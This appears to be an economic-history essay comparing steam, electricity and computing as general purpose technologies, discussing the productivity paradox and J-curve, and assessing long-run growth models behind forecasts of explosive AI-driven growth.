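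Removing one cause at a time counts the shared gain under each cause. In the factory example, the gain falls by $2,000 without the move and by $4,500 without the American methods. These amounts add up to $6,500, but the actual gain was $5,500.

The model also depends on Alvarez-Cuadrado and Pintea's assumption that in 1948 these countries had half the capital they would eventually want. They treated the gap with American technology as another form of this shortfall, so their figure for reconstruction may include some catch-up.

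### When growth should have slowed

In 1970 these explanations would have fitted the previous twenty years about equally well, but they implied very different futures.

A forecaster who attributed this growth to a burst of invention had no reason to expect a slowdown. If Japanese output per hour had kept growing at 7.1% a year, it would have nearly quadrupled again by 1990.

If workers leaving farms were the main source of fast growth, that growth would last as long as there were farm workers to move. The share of workers in farming was falling by about one percentage point a year in both Italy and France. At that pace, France would have reached the British level of 5% around 1980, and Italy around 1985.

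If Europe was catching up, its growth would slow as the gap closed. In 1960, France's TFP was 72% of the American level and growing about 2 percentage points a year faster, which would have closed the gap by about 1977. This date is rough because the estimate combines two datasets and assumes that copying gets no harder as the gap narrows.

The reconstruction explanation implied that fast growth would end earlier, but its supporters would have disagreed about when. In Alvarez-Cuadrado and Pintea's model, most of the effect is over by 1960, while in Vonyó's estimates it lasts until the end of the golden age. The answer depends on the trend line, which was the weak point of Vonyó's regression. If good institutions were the cause, fast growth had no natural end date, though it could stop whenever the political bargain broke down.

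Vonyó, writing about Hungary, says contemporaries could not foresee that the golden age was a one-off. Jánossy, who wrote *The End of the Economic Miracle*, was an exception.

### After 1973

Growth slowed sharply in all five countries, including the one that had not been catching up with anyone. The figures are again from Crafts and Woltjer:

| Output per hour, % a year | 1950–74 | 1974–90 | Change |
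|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.7 | 1.3 | −1.4 |
| Britain | 3.3 | 2.1 | −1.2 |
| France | 5.5 | 3.1 | −2.5 |
| West Germany | 5.6 | 3.2 | −2.4 |
| Japan | 7.1 | 3.5 | −3.6 |

The American slowdown can't have come from running out of farm workers to move into other jobs, war damage to repair or foreign technology to copy. If whatever caused it slowed growth in the other countries by about as much, it explains more than half of the slowdown in France and West Germany and about 40% of Japan's. The end of the special postwar sources of growth would then account for roughly the rest, about 1 percentage point a year in the two European countries and 2 in Japan. This split is crude because the 1973 oil shock and the inflation that followed did not hit every country equally.

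The followers kept gaining on the United States, but more slowly, as the catch-up explanation predicts for countries getting closer to the leader. West Germany's lead in annual growth shrank from 2.9 percentage points to 1.9, and Japan's from 4.4 to 2.2. The causes of West Germany's growth also seem to have changed over time. *West German Growth and Institutions, 1945-90* finds that inputs and catch-up can't fully account for growth in the 1950s, when the effect of reconstruction should have been strongest, but that investment, catch-up and a declining labour input explain growth from 1960 to 1973 well.

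A forecaster in 1970 who had correctly divided past growth among all these causes would still have been too optimistic. Most of the causes helped other countries catch up with the United States, so knowing them would not have shown that American growth was about to halve.

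## Steam, electricity and computers as precedents

American growth stayed slow from the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s, while computers spread through offices and factories. Some economists concluded that computers did little for productivity. Others thought that statisticians were missing the gains, or that the gains would come late, as they had with steam and electricity. To compare the three technologies, economic historians had to measure how much each one added to growth.

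### Growth accounting for one technology

Growth accountants isolate a technology by splitting the accounts in two places. They separate the equipment that embodies it from all other capital, and they separate TFP growth in the industry that makes the equipment from TFP growth everywhere else. In the version that Crafts and Woltjer use, computing adds this much to annual growth in output per hour:

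$$\alpha_C\,\Delta\ln(K_C/L) + \varphi\,\Delta\ln A_C$$

K_C/L is the computing equipment used per hour of work, and α_C is the share of national income that this equipment earns. A_C is TFP in the industry that makes the equipment, and φ is that industry's Domar weight, its sales divided by GDP. The first term is the gain from using computers, and the second is the gain from making them more efficiently.

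David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, reports figures for the first term from Daniel Sichel. From 1987 to 1993 the American stock of computer hardware grew by about 17% a year and earned 0.9% of national income. Software grew by about 15% and earned 0.7%. Together they added

$$(0.009 \times 17) + (0.007 \times 15) \approx 0.26$$

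percentage points a year. Computers were spreading very fast, but they were still too small a part of the economy to add much.

The formula omits spillovers, because the gains that other firms make by copying appear as TFP growth in their own industries. Economists have no agreed way to measure spillovers, and the estimate for electricity depends heavily on the method chosen.

Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, points out that the result is also a gross figure. As with railroads, it includes the return that the same money would have earned elsewhere. Fogel's social saving comes closer to measuring the net gain, which can be tiny. Nick von Tunzelmann estimated that Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower if James Watt had not invented his improved steam engine in 1769.

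### The three technologies compared

Crafts and Woltjer put the three technologies side by side. Computing here includes software and communications equipment.

| Points added to annual growth in output per hour | Capital deepening | TFP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain, 1760–1830 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.014 |
| Steam, 1830–70 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Steam, 1870–1910 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
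| Electricity, US, 1899–1919 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Electricity, 1919–29, without spillovers | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Electricity, 1919–29, with spillovers | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Electricity, 1929–41 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Computing, US, 1974–95 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Computing, 1995–2004 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 1.50 |
| Computing, 2004–12 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

Steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth during the classic years of the Industrial Revolution. In 1830 income from steam engines was about 0.4% of national income, so even if the stock of engines per hour worked had grown by 10% a year, it would have added only 0.04 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Early engines burned a lot of coal, and water power remained cheaper for most users. Engines did not get cheaper between 1800 and about 1840, but the price of steam power then roughly halved by the mid-1850s.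 Railways, which began to spread after 1830, account for much of steam's later contribution. Its effect on productivity growth peaked nearly a century after Watt's patent.

Counting spillovers is unlikely to raise steam's contribution to growth above computing's. As an upper bound, Crafts credited steam with all the total factor productivity growth in cotton, wool and iron from 1780 to 1860. This added 0.22 percentage points a year, but steam's total contribution was still below computing's before 1995.

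By these figures, computing was already adding more than twice as much to growth in 1974–95 as steam ever had. Crafts concluded that the real puzzle was why economists had expected more from computers so soon.

Part of computing's lead comes from better statistics. When this year's $1,000 computer is twice as fast as last year's, American statisticians count it as roughly two of last year's machines. This "hedonic" method raises both the measured output of computer makers and the measured growth of the stock of computers. Nobody has comparable price data for steam engines or early electric motors, so their quality improvements are partly missing from the table. Crafts and Woltjer doubt that better data would bring electricity close to computing, noting that prices of motors and steam power fell much more slowly than computer prices, which dropped by 22% a year in 1974–95.

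### How electricity changed factories

American factories took about forty years to get much out of electricity, and David, in *Computer and Dynamo*, used their experience to explain why gains from computers were taking so long. Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in 1881. According to *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT*, only 3% of American homes had electric light by 1900, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories. The motors' share reached about half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

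In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The first factory owners to buy electric motors usually kept this arrangement. Under "group drive", each motor turned a section of shafting that powered several machines, so the owner paid for motors but still had the shafts and the old building.

The larger gains came with "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain how this let engineers redesign the whole plant. Walls no longer had to hold up heavy shafting, so firms could put up lighter, single-storey buildings. They could also place machines in the order materials passed through them and change one department without shutting down the others.

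Firms were slow to switch because their old plants still worked, and scrapping them did not pay. Electricity was also expensive at first. Its real price fell by only 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the following decade and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. In the 1920s firms invested heavily in new plants, which they could design around unit drive.

Manufacturing TFP growth rose from about 0.5% a year in 1899–1919 to 5.3% in 1919–29. It was faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Capital per unit of output fell in all but two of 17 groups, as expected if unit drive saved on buildings and shafting.

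David also showed algebraically why the largest gains should come late. Suppose a new method cuts a factory's costs by 40%. When the share of factories using it rises from 30% to 40%, the average cost falls from 88% of its old level to 84%, a drop of 4.5%. When the share rises from 60% to 70%, the average falls from 76% to 72%, a drop of 5.3%. The same ten-point increase causes a larger percentage drop when costs are already lower, so if adoption follows a symmetrical S-shaped path, TFP grows fastest after the halfway point.

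### The regression behind the higher figure

The broad surge in the 1920s fits David's account, but it doesn't show how much of the surge was due to electricity. To estimate that, David examined whether TFP growth accelerated more in industries where the use of electric motors on individual machines grew faster.

In an invented example of the method, motor power per hour of work grows by 10% a year in industry A and not at all in industry B. TFP growth rises by 5 percentage points in A and 3 in B. The two-point difference implies that each 1% of growth in motor power adds 0.2 points to TFP growth. If motor power grew by 6% a year in manufacturing as a whole, electricity's spillovers added 1.2 points to its annual TFP growth.

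David and Wright's regression implies that unit drive added 2.4 points a year to manufacturing TFP growth in the 1920s. Manufacturing was about 30% of the economy, so this is about 0.7 points a year for the whole economy. Crafts used that figure in 2001, which brought electricity's total contribution for the decade to about 1 point a year. Crafts and Woltjer use a later estimate with much smaller spillovers, which gives a total of 0.37 points. Without any spillovers, the total is 0.14. The estimates differ by a factor of seven, almost entirely because economists treat spillovers differently.

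The regression can't separate electricity from other changes in the same plants. David and Wright themselves stress the end of mass immigration, which had brought more than a million Europeans a year before 1914. The war interrupted immigration, and Congress restricted it in the early 1920s. After 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. Manufacturers were also adopting Ford's assembly methods, mechanical handling of materials and continuous chemical processes. A firm that built a new plant in 1924 probably adopted many of these methods along with electric motors.

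Like Ilzetzki's comparison of aircraft plants, the regression leaves out anything that affected every industry at once. When economic historians repeated the test on 19 manufacturing industries, growth in motors accounted for about a fifth of the differences between them, and an industry with no growth in motors would still have sped up by more than 2 points a year. They found no link for the 1930s.

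For the same reason, the regression would miss any gain that electricity brought equally to all industries, for example by making power more reliable. David and Wright argue that the changes in motors and wages were largely independent but coincided in the 1920s and strengthened each other, because a plant that depended on a continuous flow of materials gained more from steady, experienced workers. They don't try to divide the surge between the two.

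### The Solow paradox

In July 1987 Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists soon called this the Solow paradox, or the productivity paradox. Official data published in 1998 showed output per hour growing by 0.83% a year from 1988 to 1996, more than 2 percentage points below its rate from 1950 to 1972.

David grouped the explanations into three. The first was that the statistics missed gains such as a bank's round-the-clock service or an airline's better booking system, which hardly show up in measured output. The second was that enthusiasts had oversold computers. The third, which David favoured, was a long transition in which firms had to reorganise before computers raised productivity. He thought the personal computer had made reorganising harder. Offices used it for better-looking documents and new kinds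 of report, while the structure of the work stayed much the same.

Policymakers faced the same question in the mid-1990s, when unemployment was low and the usual models implied that interest rates should rise. Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan distrusted the productivity figures because they did not fit the surge in spending on computers. He told Congress in July 1996 that the country was experiencing a "once-in-a-century" change. The Princeton economists Alan Blinder and Richard Quandt replied in 1997 that the gains might come only after a long and painful transition.

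### The dispute over the late 1990s

Growth in output per hour then sped up, and economists began to argue about why. Stephen Oliner and Sichel, both at the Federal Reserve, credited computers. According to Crafts, they estimated that computing added about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth until the mid-1990s and more than twice that in the late 1990s. Growth rose by one point between the first and second halves of the decade, and they attributed about two thirds of that increase to the use of information technology and the production of computers.

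Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh also estimated that the contribution from the use of computing equipment had risen, but only to 0.63 percentage points a year in 1995–98, from 0.35 in the first half of the decade. Most of the gap between the two teams' estimates arises because Jorgenson and Stiroh counted the services of cars, appliances and other household durables as part of national income, which makes computing's share of the total smaller.

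Robert Gordon, who later gave the wartime account of the postwar boom, was the leading sceptic. He argued in 2000 that about half a point of the roughly 1.3-point pickup in productivity growth was cyclical, reflecting higher utilization in the boom. After also subtracting the contributions of extra computing capital and faster progress in making computers, he found no acceleration in TFP in the rest of the economy. Gordon accepted that firms had bought more computers, but denied that this had made them more efficient than an equal investment in anything else would have.

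Sichel's accounts show why the cyclical adjustment mattered so much. TFP outside computer making added 0.51 percentage points a year to growth in 1974–95 and 1.13 in 1996–2000. If half a point of that 0.6-point rise was cyclical, computers could account for almost none of it, but if none was cyclical, computers may have been raising efficiency across the economy.

Output per hour kept growing quickly through the 2001 recession and for several years afterwards. If it had risen in the boom mainly because firms were working people harder, it should have fallen back when demand weakened, so its continued growth counts heavily against a mainly cyclical explanation.

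Stiroh tested the other half of Gordon's argument with industry data. He sorted industries by how heavily they had relied on information technology before the pickup and compared how much growth in output per hour rose in each group afterwards. Sorting on earlier use matters because a booming industry might buy computers with its profits, so later purchases could be a result of the boom. He found that industries that made information technology or used it most intensively accounted for virtually all of the acceleration. His earlier study of 1974 to 1991 had found no effect of computer investment on an industry's TFP.

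Stiroh's finding rules out the claim that only computer makers became more productive. It is weaker evidence of spillovers, because output per hour also rises through capital deepening, and the heaviest computer users were buying the most equipment.

In 2001 the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, disputed the role of computers. It found that six industries, among them retailing, wholesaling and securities trading, accounted for almost all of the net acceleration in productivity growth. In general retailing it emphasised competition from Walmart, whose large stores and efficient logistics forced rivals to copy its methods or lose customers.

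This kind of competition can raise average productivity without new technology because work moves to the more productive shops, just as workers leaving farms raised the average in postwar Europe.

But Stiroh and McKinsey were partly explaining the same gains. Economists usually class retailing, wholesaling and securities trading as heavy users of information technology, so Walmart's growth supports both accounts. Choosing between them would require knowing how far Walmart could have expanded without computers to track its stock. Daly (2026) recalls in *The AI Moment?* that wholesalers and retailers in the 1990s used inventory systems to cut their warehouse stock, which suggests that some of the gain needed both the computers and the management.

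Daly lists deregulation, globalisation and stable food and energy prices as other favourable conditions. Labour was also scarce in the late 1990s, as it had been in the 1920s, so employers had an unusually strong reason to use less of it.

Despite the dispute, there is good evidence that computing contributed substantially to growth through the equipment itself and the industries that made it. How much computers raised efficiency elsewhere is still uncertain. In 2001, Crafts thought spillovers probably explained a significant part of the TFP pickup, but nobody had been able to measure them.

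### Revisions, forecasts and the slowdown after 2004

Economists in the 1990s were also arguing over numbers that later changed. Daly notes that the figures arriving in 1995 and 1996 showed no pickup in output per hour, and that later revisions put the start of the acceleration before 1995. Greenspan's suspicion was therefore partly right. At the peak, the early figures were too high. In August 2001 the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of growth in output per hour in 2000 from 4.3% to 3.0%.

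Forecasters who had watched the boom mostly expected some of it to last. Oliner and Sichel projected in 2002 that output per hour would grow 2% to 2.75% a year. Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Stiroh gave a central estimate of 2.2% for the following decade and a range of 1.3% to 2.9%, depending largely on how fast they assumed the technology would improve.

Output per hour grew by roughly 2.5% a year from 2000 to 2010, inside both forecast ranges, but most of that growth came early in the decade. Chad Syverson, a University of Chicago economist, gives growth rates of nearly 3.0% a year for 1995–2004 and about 1.5% for the 2010s in *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), written for the Economic Innovation Group. A forecaster who got the ten-year average right could have missed the slowdown.

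Computing explains only part of the rise and fall in the growth of output per hour. Its contribution rose by 0.73 percentage points after 1995, about half of the pickup, and fell by 0.86 points after 2004, a little over half of the slowdown. The rest came from changes elsewhere that aren't identified in the growth accounts.

The boom also fits poorly with David's estimates of how quickly computers spread. He estimated that they supplied 0.56% of the services of business equipment in 1979 and 13.8% in 1990, and he extended the trend to just under 38% in 1997. If the largest gains come after the share passes 50%, computing's contribution should have peaked later than it did. It rose sharply from 1995 and more than halved after 2004. David had warned against using the dynamo's history to predict the timing of computing's gains.

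### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson restated the case for delay as a problem of measurement. A firm that adopts a general purpose technology has to retrain its staff and redesign its work. This is an investment, because the new methods will help produce output for years. But accountants record the wages of the people doing it as a cost and don't count what they create as output, whereas statisticians would count an office block built by the same people.

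Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of output a year. For two years, ten of them redesign the firm's work around new software. In the third year the ten return to production, and the new methods raise output by 4%.

| Year | Workers in production | Workers on the redesign | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
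| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

Measured productivity follows a J-shaped path, falling by 10% in year 1 and then jumping by almost 16% in year 3. The fall is an illusion, because the firm was also producing a redesign worth 20 units, which measured output leaves out. The jump is partly an illusion too, because most of it comes from workers returning to their old jobs. The remaining 4 units are a 20% return on the redesign. Growth accountants don't count the redesign as capital, so they record this return as TFP growth, even though the firm paid for the redesign that produced it.

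Measured growth is too low only while unmeasured investment is increasing. In year 2 the firm spends as much on the redesign as in year 1, so its measured output doesn't fall further. For the J-curve to lower measured growth by a full percentage point every year for ten years, unmeasured investment would have to keep rising until it reached about 10% of output. For comparison, American firms spend roughly 13% or 14% of GDP on all the buildings, equipment, software and research that statisticians do measure.

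Syverson reports that earlier technologies may have depressed measured productivity for well over a decade, with cumulative errors of more than 10%. "The Productivity J-Curve" uses stock-market values to estimate how much unmeasured capital firms built alongside their computers, software and research. It puts true total factor productivity 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017.

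These figures are large, but they explain little of the slowdown after 2004. Between the two dates the gap widened by about 4%, or 0.3 points a year. In Boppart and Li's data, TFP growth slowed by 1.4 points. Even if the official figures had understated nothing before 2004, the correction would account for less than a quarter of the slowdown.

### Telling a late payoff from no payoff

Low measured gains are consistent with both a J-curve and a technology that never pays off. If the firm's redesign had failed, output in year 3 would have returned to 1.00, and the figures for years 0 to 2 would have been the same. Syverson is right that slow measured growth does not show that a technology is having no effect, but slow growth is not evidence of a later payoff either.

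Steam, electricity and computers don't help much in estimating how often slow starts lead to large gains, because economists chose to study them after they had succeeded. A fair estimate would have to include technologies that started slowly and stayed small. David acknowledged that firms spend some of their resources during a transition on "blind alleys" that they later abandon.

Measuring the uncounted investment would help test whether the J-curve explains the missing growth. If firms are investing heavily in this way, many employees should be spending time on training and redesign, and firms should be paying more for outside help with both. A researcher could survey how much time employees spend on this work and compare its cost with the missing growth. If output per hour is 2% lower than a forecaster expected and firms spend 0.5% of output on such work, the J-curve explains at most a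 quarter of the shortfall.

Economists can test whether the redesign is working by following firms that reorganised early, since high spending alone would not show it. Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found in the 1990s that firms gained from computers with a lag, after reorganising their work. If a delay explains low gains, early reorganisers should pull ahead of similar firms that bought the same equipment and changed nothing else. If they haven't after several years, the technology is probably weaker than its supporters hope. The comparison could mislead, because well-managed firms may both reorganise earlier and grow faster anyway.

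Stock prices are a less reliable guide. Investors will pay more for a firm than its buildings and machines are worth if they think it has built valuable new methods, which is why "The Productivity J-Curve" uses market values. But investors also paid a great deal for internet companies in early 2000, shortly before many of them collapsed.

The speed of adoption doesn't distinguish electricity from computers either. From 1899 to 1914, the share of mechanical power in American manufacturing that came from motors driving individual machines grew by about 26% a year, while manufacturing TFP barely moved. David estimates that computers' share of the services of business equipment grew at almost exactly the same rate from 1979 to 1997. The surge that followed electrification helped start a period of fast growth that lasted into the 1970s, whereas the computer boom lasted about nine years.

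## Whether the long history of accelerating growth predicts an AI explosion

Computing, the largest of the three precedents, added 1.5 percentage points a year to American growth at its peak. Some forecasters, drawing on a much longer record, think AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year. Over thousands of years, they argue, more people produced more ideas, better methods fed more people, and growth sped up until richer families began having fewer children. If AI could do the work of people, the economy could use its output to build more workers, and growth would speed up again.

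Other researchers doubt that the loop explains the record. They see long stretches of fairly steady growth broken by two or three jumps, each with its own causes.

### The model and its doubling times

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) combines two older ideas. The first is that a larger population should improve its methods faster, because one person's use of an idea doesn't stop anyone else from using it. The second is that, until recently, better methods increased the population rather than living standards. If labour has a weight of two thirds in farm output and land one third, methods that are 1% better can feed 3% more people at the same standard of living. So if the growth rate of total factor productivity is proportional to the number of people, the population growth rate is too.

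In a more general form, the growth rate g depends on the size of the economy Y:

$$g = s\,Y^{B}$$

Here s is a constant and B is the scale effect. If B is 0, growth is steady. If B is 1, as in Kremer's model, the growth rate doubles whenever the economy does. An economy that took 1,000 years to double then needs 500 years for the next doubling, 250 for the one after, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 2,000 years, so the formula gives infinite output on a definite date. The same happens for any B above 0, though more slowly if B is less than 1.

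In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of population data. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date they seem to have picked as a joke. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another after the last ice age. Those that began with more people had faster technological change and population growth. The Old World was ahead of the Americas, which were ahead of Australia and Tasmania. This fits the model's prediction, but there are only a handful of such societies, and Eurasia also had more plants and animals suited to farming, an obvious confounder.

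### Fitting twelve thousand years of output

The most careful statistical version is *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) by David Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He used estimates of world output from 10,000 BC (about $1.6 billion in 1990 prices) to 2019 ($73.6 trillion). He let random shocks such as plagues affect later growth, partly because he hoped this would make infinite output only one of several possibilities. He estimated B at 0.55, and output still became infinite in almost every simulation that started from 2019, with a median year of 2047.

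World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. With B at 0.55, each doubling takes 68% as long as the last, so the next four would take 13, 9, 6 and 4 years, and output would reach infinity in about 2060. Roodman's date of 2047 is earlier because his curve implies faster recent growth than actually occurred. With his value of B, a smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047 would already have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, but actual growth has averaged about 3.7% a year since 2000.

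Most of the historical figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of Roodman's simulations, but the model's errors cluster in time. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was far above what the model predicted from earlier data, and since 1990 it has been below. When Roodman fitted the model to population alone, the median date for reaching infinity moved to 2175. When he fitted it to income per person, the median simulated path reached infinity before 6600 BC. Income per person barely changed for thousands of years and then rose sharply, and a single smooth law can't easily produce that pattern.

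In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, because real innovations take time to spread and that delay is enough to prevent it. When he ran a version of the model in which production uses up natural resources, the boom turned into a collapse. He concludes that long-run growth is unstable and could lead to either a boom or a collapse.

### Growth as a few separate jumps

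Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described the same history as three periods of steady growth:

| Growth mode | Years for output to double | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 | 2020 |

His curve missed the data by 1.7% on average, against 10% for the best simple hyperbola, though it had more adjustable parameters. The economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If the next growth mode is faster by a similar factor, the world economy will double every one to two weeks.

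The industrial date is so late because Hanson estimated a very gradual changeover from farming to industrial growth. By his estimates, the world economy should have been growing by about 5.5% a year in 2020, halfway between the two rates. So his model, like Roodman's, overestimated recent growth.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel found very little support for a continuous acceleration before the Industrial Revolution and thought a single step up in growth fitted the evidence at least as well. He also questioned Kremer's model, because estimating one of its parameters from newer data may remove the acceleration and because his reading on early agriculture suggested that innovation mattered less than the model assumes.

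Research on productivity also supports the view that growth has accelerated in steps. Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2023) finds that total factor productivity (TFP) rises by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages, and that the amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds the same pattern across countries and periods. This means the growth rate slowly falls between steps. If TFP stands at 100 and gains 2 points a year, its growth rate is 2% now but only 1% by the time it reaches 200.

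Even if past growth came in steps, another step could still follow. Roodman replied to Garfinkel that Hanson's growth modes also lead to an explosion if new ones keep coming, since each is shorter than the last. Roodman accepted that growth may come in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that they are all in the past.

### What the figures before 1800 can bear

Charles Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999) reused Kremer's population figures, which show why both readings remain plausible. The last column is the time population would take to double at each period's average growth rate.

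| Period | World population, millions | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 to 5 | 15,500 |
| 5000–4000 BC | 5 to 7 | 2,100 |
| 4000–2000 BC | 7 to 27 | 1,000 |
| 2000–500 BC | 27 to 100 | 800 |
| 500 BC–AD 600 | 100 to 200 | 1,100 |
| AD 600–1500 | 200 to 425 | 830 |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 | 330 |
| 1750–1850 | 720 to 1,200 | 140 |
| 1850–1950 | 1,200 to 2,500 | 90 |

World population growth hardly accelerated between 4000 BC and AD 1500. The world had about twenty times as many people in the Middle Ages as in 3000 BC, so by Kremer's rule its population should have grown about twenty times as fast. With Roodman's weaker scale effect, it should still have grown five times as fast. The figures look much more like the steady growth of Hanson's farming mode. After 1500, though, the doubling time shrinks from one period to the next, as the hyperbola predicts, rather than falling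 in a single step.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this second point in reply to Garfinkel. He added that anyone can fit a series of steps to the growth record by choosing enough dates, and that plagues and wars could hide a slow acceleration for a thousand years.

The early data are too poor to settle whether the long history of accelerating growth predicts an AI explosion. According to Garfinkel, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC ultimately come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Published series rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because their compilers copied from one another. One standard database lists an uncertainty of plus or minus 75% for AD 1.

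An error well inside that range can reverse the trend. If the world had 170 million people in AD 1, population doubled about every 1,850 years before that date and every 1,130 years from then until 1500. If it had 255 million, the doubling times were about 1,670 and 2,030 years, so growth slowed instead. Christiano accepted that the estimates for this period are mostly unreliable, but thought the rest of the record still favoured continuous acceleration.

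Roodman tested the effect of bad data by raising all the early figures in proportion to their uncertainty, then lowering them all. The median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. But this test moves every early figure in the same direction, and the trend is most sensitive to an error that affects one date but not its neighbours.

The income figures add little. For the years before 1500, Roodman filled the gaps between the few available estimates by assuming that income per person rose along with population, so the output series mostly repeats the population series. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues more broadly that forecasts from large-scale models of history assume the pattern they are supposed to explain.

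### Why Britain, and whether it matters

How the Industrial Revolution happened matters a great deal to a forecaster if it needed an unusual set of circumstances, but little if the world economy was bound to speed up once it was large enough. China had many times Britain's population in 1750, so population alone doesn't explain where industry began, though Kremer's model covers the world as a whole and isn't meant to explain that.

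Robert Allen, an economic historian, argues that machines that saved labour and burned coal became profitable in Britain first because wages there were high and coal was cheap. Other historians dispute how high the wages were. Kenneth Pomeranz argues that the richest part of China was about as prosperous as England until late in the eighteenth century, and that both were running short of land. In his view, Britain escaped this shortage because it had coal within reach and because its American colonies sent cotton, sugar and timber that it lacked the land to produce. Joel Mokyr instead stresses knowledge and culture, arguing that British scientists, engineers and craftsmen shared what they learned and expected to put it to practical use.

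Pomeranz's account is the hardest to reconcile with a smooth law of growth because it depends on geography and conquest. Steam's measured contribution to growth before 1830 was tiny, which counts against any version in which coal-fired engines started the growth, although people also used coal to heat homes and smelt iron. Mokyr's account is closest to Kremer's because ideas drive growth in both, but Mokyr emphasizes how people exchanged ideas more than how many people there were.

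These accounts would lead forecasters to watch different things. The spread of AI would depend on the price of computing relative to wages if Allen is right, and on supplies of energy and materials if Pomeranz is right. Following Mokyr's reasoning, forecasters might ask whether people can test and use the ideas that AI produces. *The Past and the Future of Innovation* (Mokyr 2017) disputes economists' predictions of slow growth.

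Explanations based on particular causes and on scale can both be right. Hanson suggests that a larger economy may get more chances to stumble on a faster way of growing. Coal and colonies might then explain why the industrial revolution came in Britain around 1800, while scale might explain why it came within a few thousand years of the first cities. There has been only one industrial revolution to study, so nobody can say whether removing one cause would have delayed it by fifty years or two thousand. In Roodman's simulated histories, one economy takes off by 3000 BC and others have still not done so in AD 5000.

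A forecaster's starting odds of another jump in growth depend on whether the chance of a jump is constant over time or rises with output. Two jumps in 12,000 years, at a constant rate, imply less than a 2% chance of another in any given century. If the chance rises with output, it is much higher now, because the world has produced most of its output since 1950.

### How AI workers would restart the loop

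In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year. At 30%, output doubles about every 2.6 years. He argues that people, capital and technology all used to grow with output, and that growth stopped accelerating when population stopped growing with output.

Roodman gives a simple example of the loop. An economy starts with one unit of each input and one unit of output. Over a generation it doubles its workers, capital, skills and technology, so output rises to 4. With four times as much to reinvest, it triples each input, including technology, in the next generation, and output rises ninefold to 36.

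In practice, technology is harder to double. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a US estimate implying that doubling research effort eventually raises TFP by about 25%. If AI workers let the economy double research effort and all other inputs, output rises by a factor of 2 × 1.25 = 2.5, which is more than double, so growth accelerates. If land or energy can't expand, doubling the other inputs might raise output only 1.6 times before the TFP gain. The total increase is then 1.6 × 1.25 = 2, and growth is steady. If doubling those inputs raises output less than 1.6 times, growth slows.

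By one calculation, growth could pass 30% a year without any new ideas if hardware that matches one human worker costs about $15,000 and the economy saves 20% of its output. The $15,000 figure depends on a very uncertain estimate of how much computation a brain does. With an estimate ten times higher, explosive growth looked unlikely at 2023 hardware prices.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They report Davidson's estimate as 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

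Their case depends less on history than Davidson's does. If AI can do nearly all work cheaply, ordinary growth models give very fast growth whether or not medieval population growth was accelerating. If the historical record has been misread, there would be one less reason to trust those models at extreme values.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies AI systems that help build their successors, but the mathematics also applies to output. He shows that growth can keep accelerating without ever reaching infinity. It reaches infinity only if the time for each cycle of the feedback loop shrinks towards zero.

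In the doubling example above, the seventh doubling after 2019 takes 1.3 years and ends around 2057, with output 128 times its 2019 level. If each doubling must take at least a year because of the time needed to build factories and run experiments, growth levels off at 100% a year. If the minimum is five years, growth never passes 15%, which is below Davidson's threshold.

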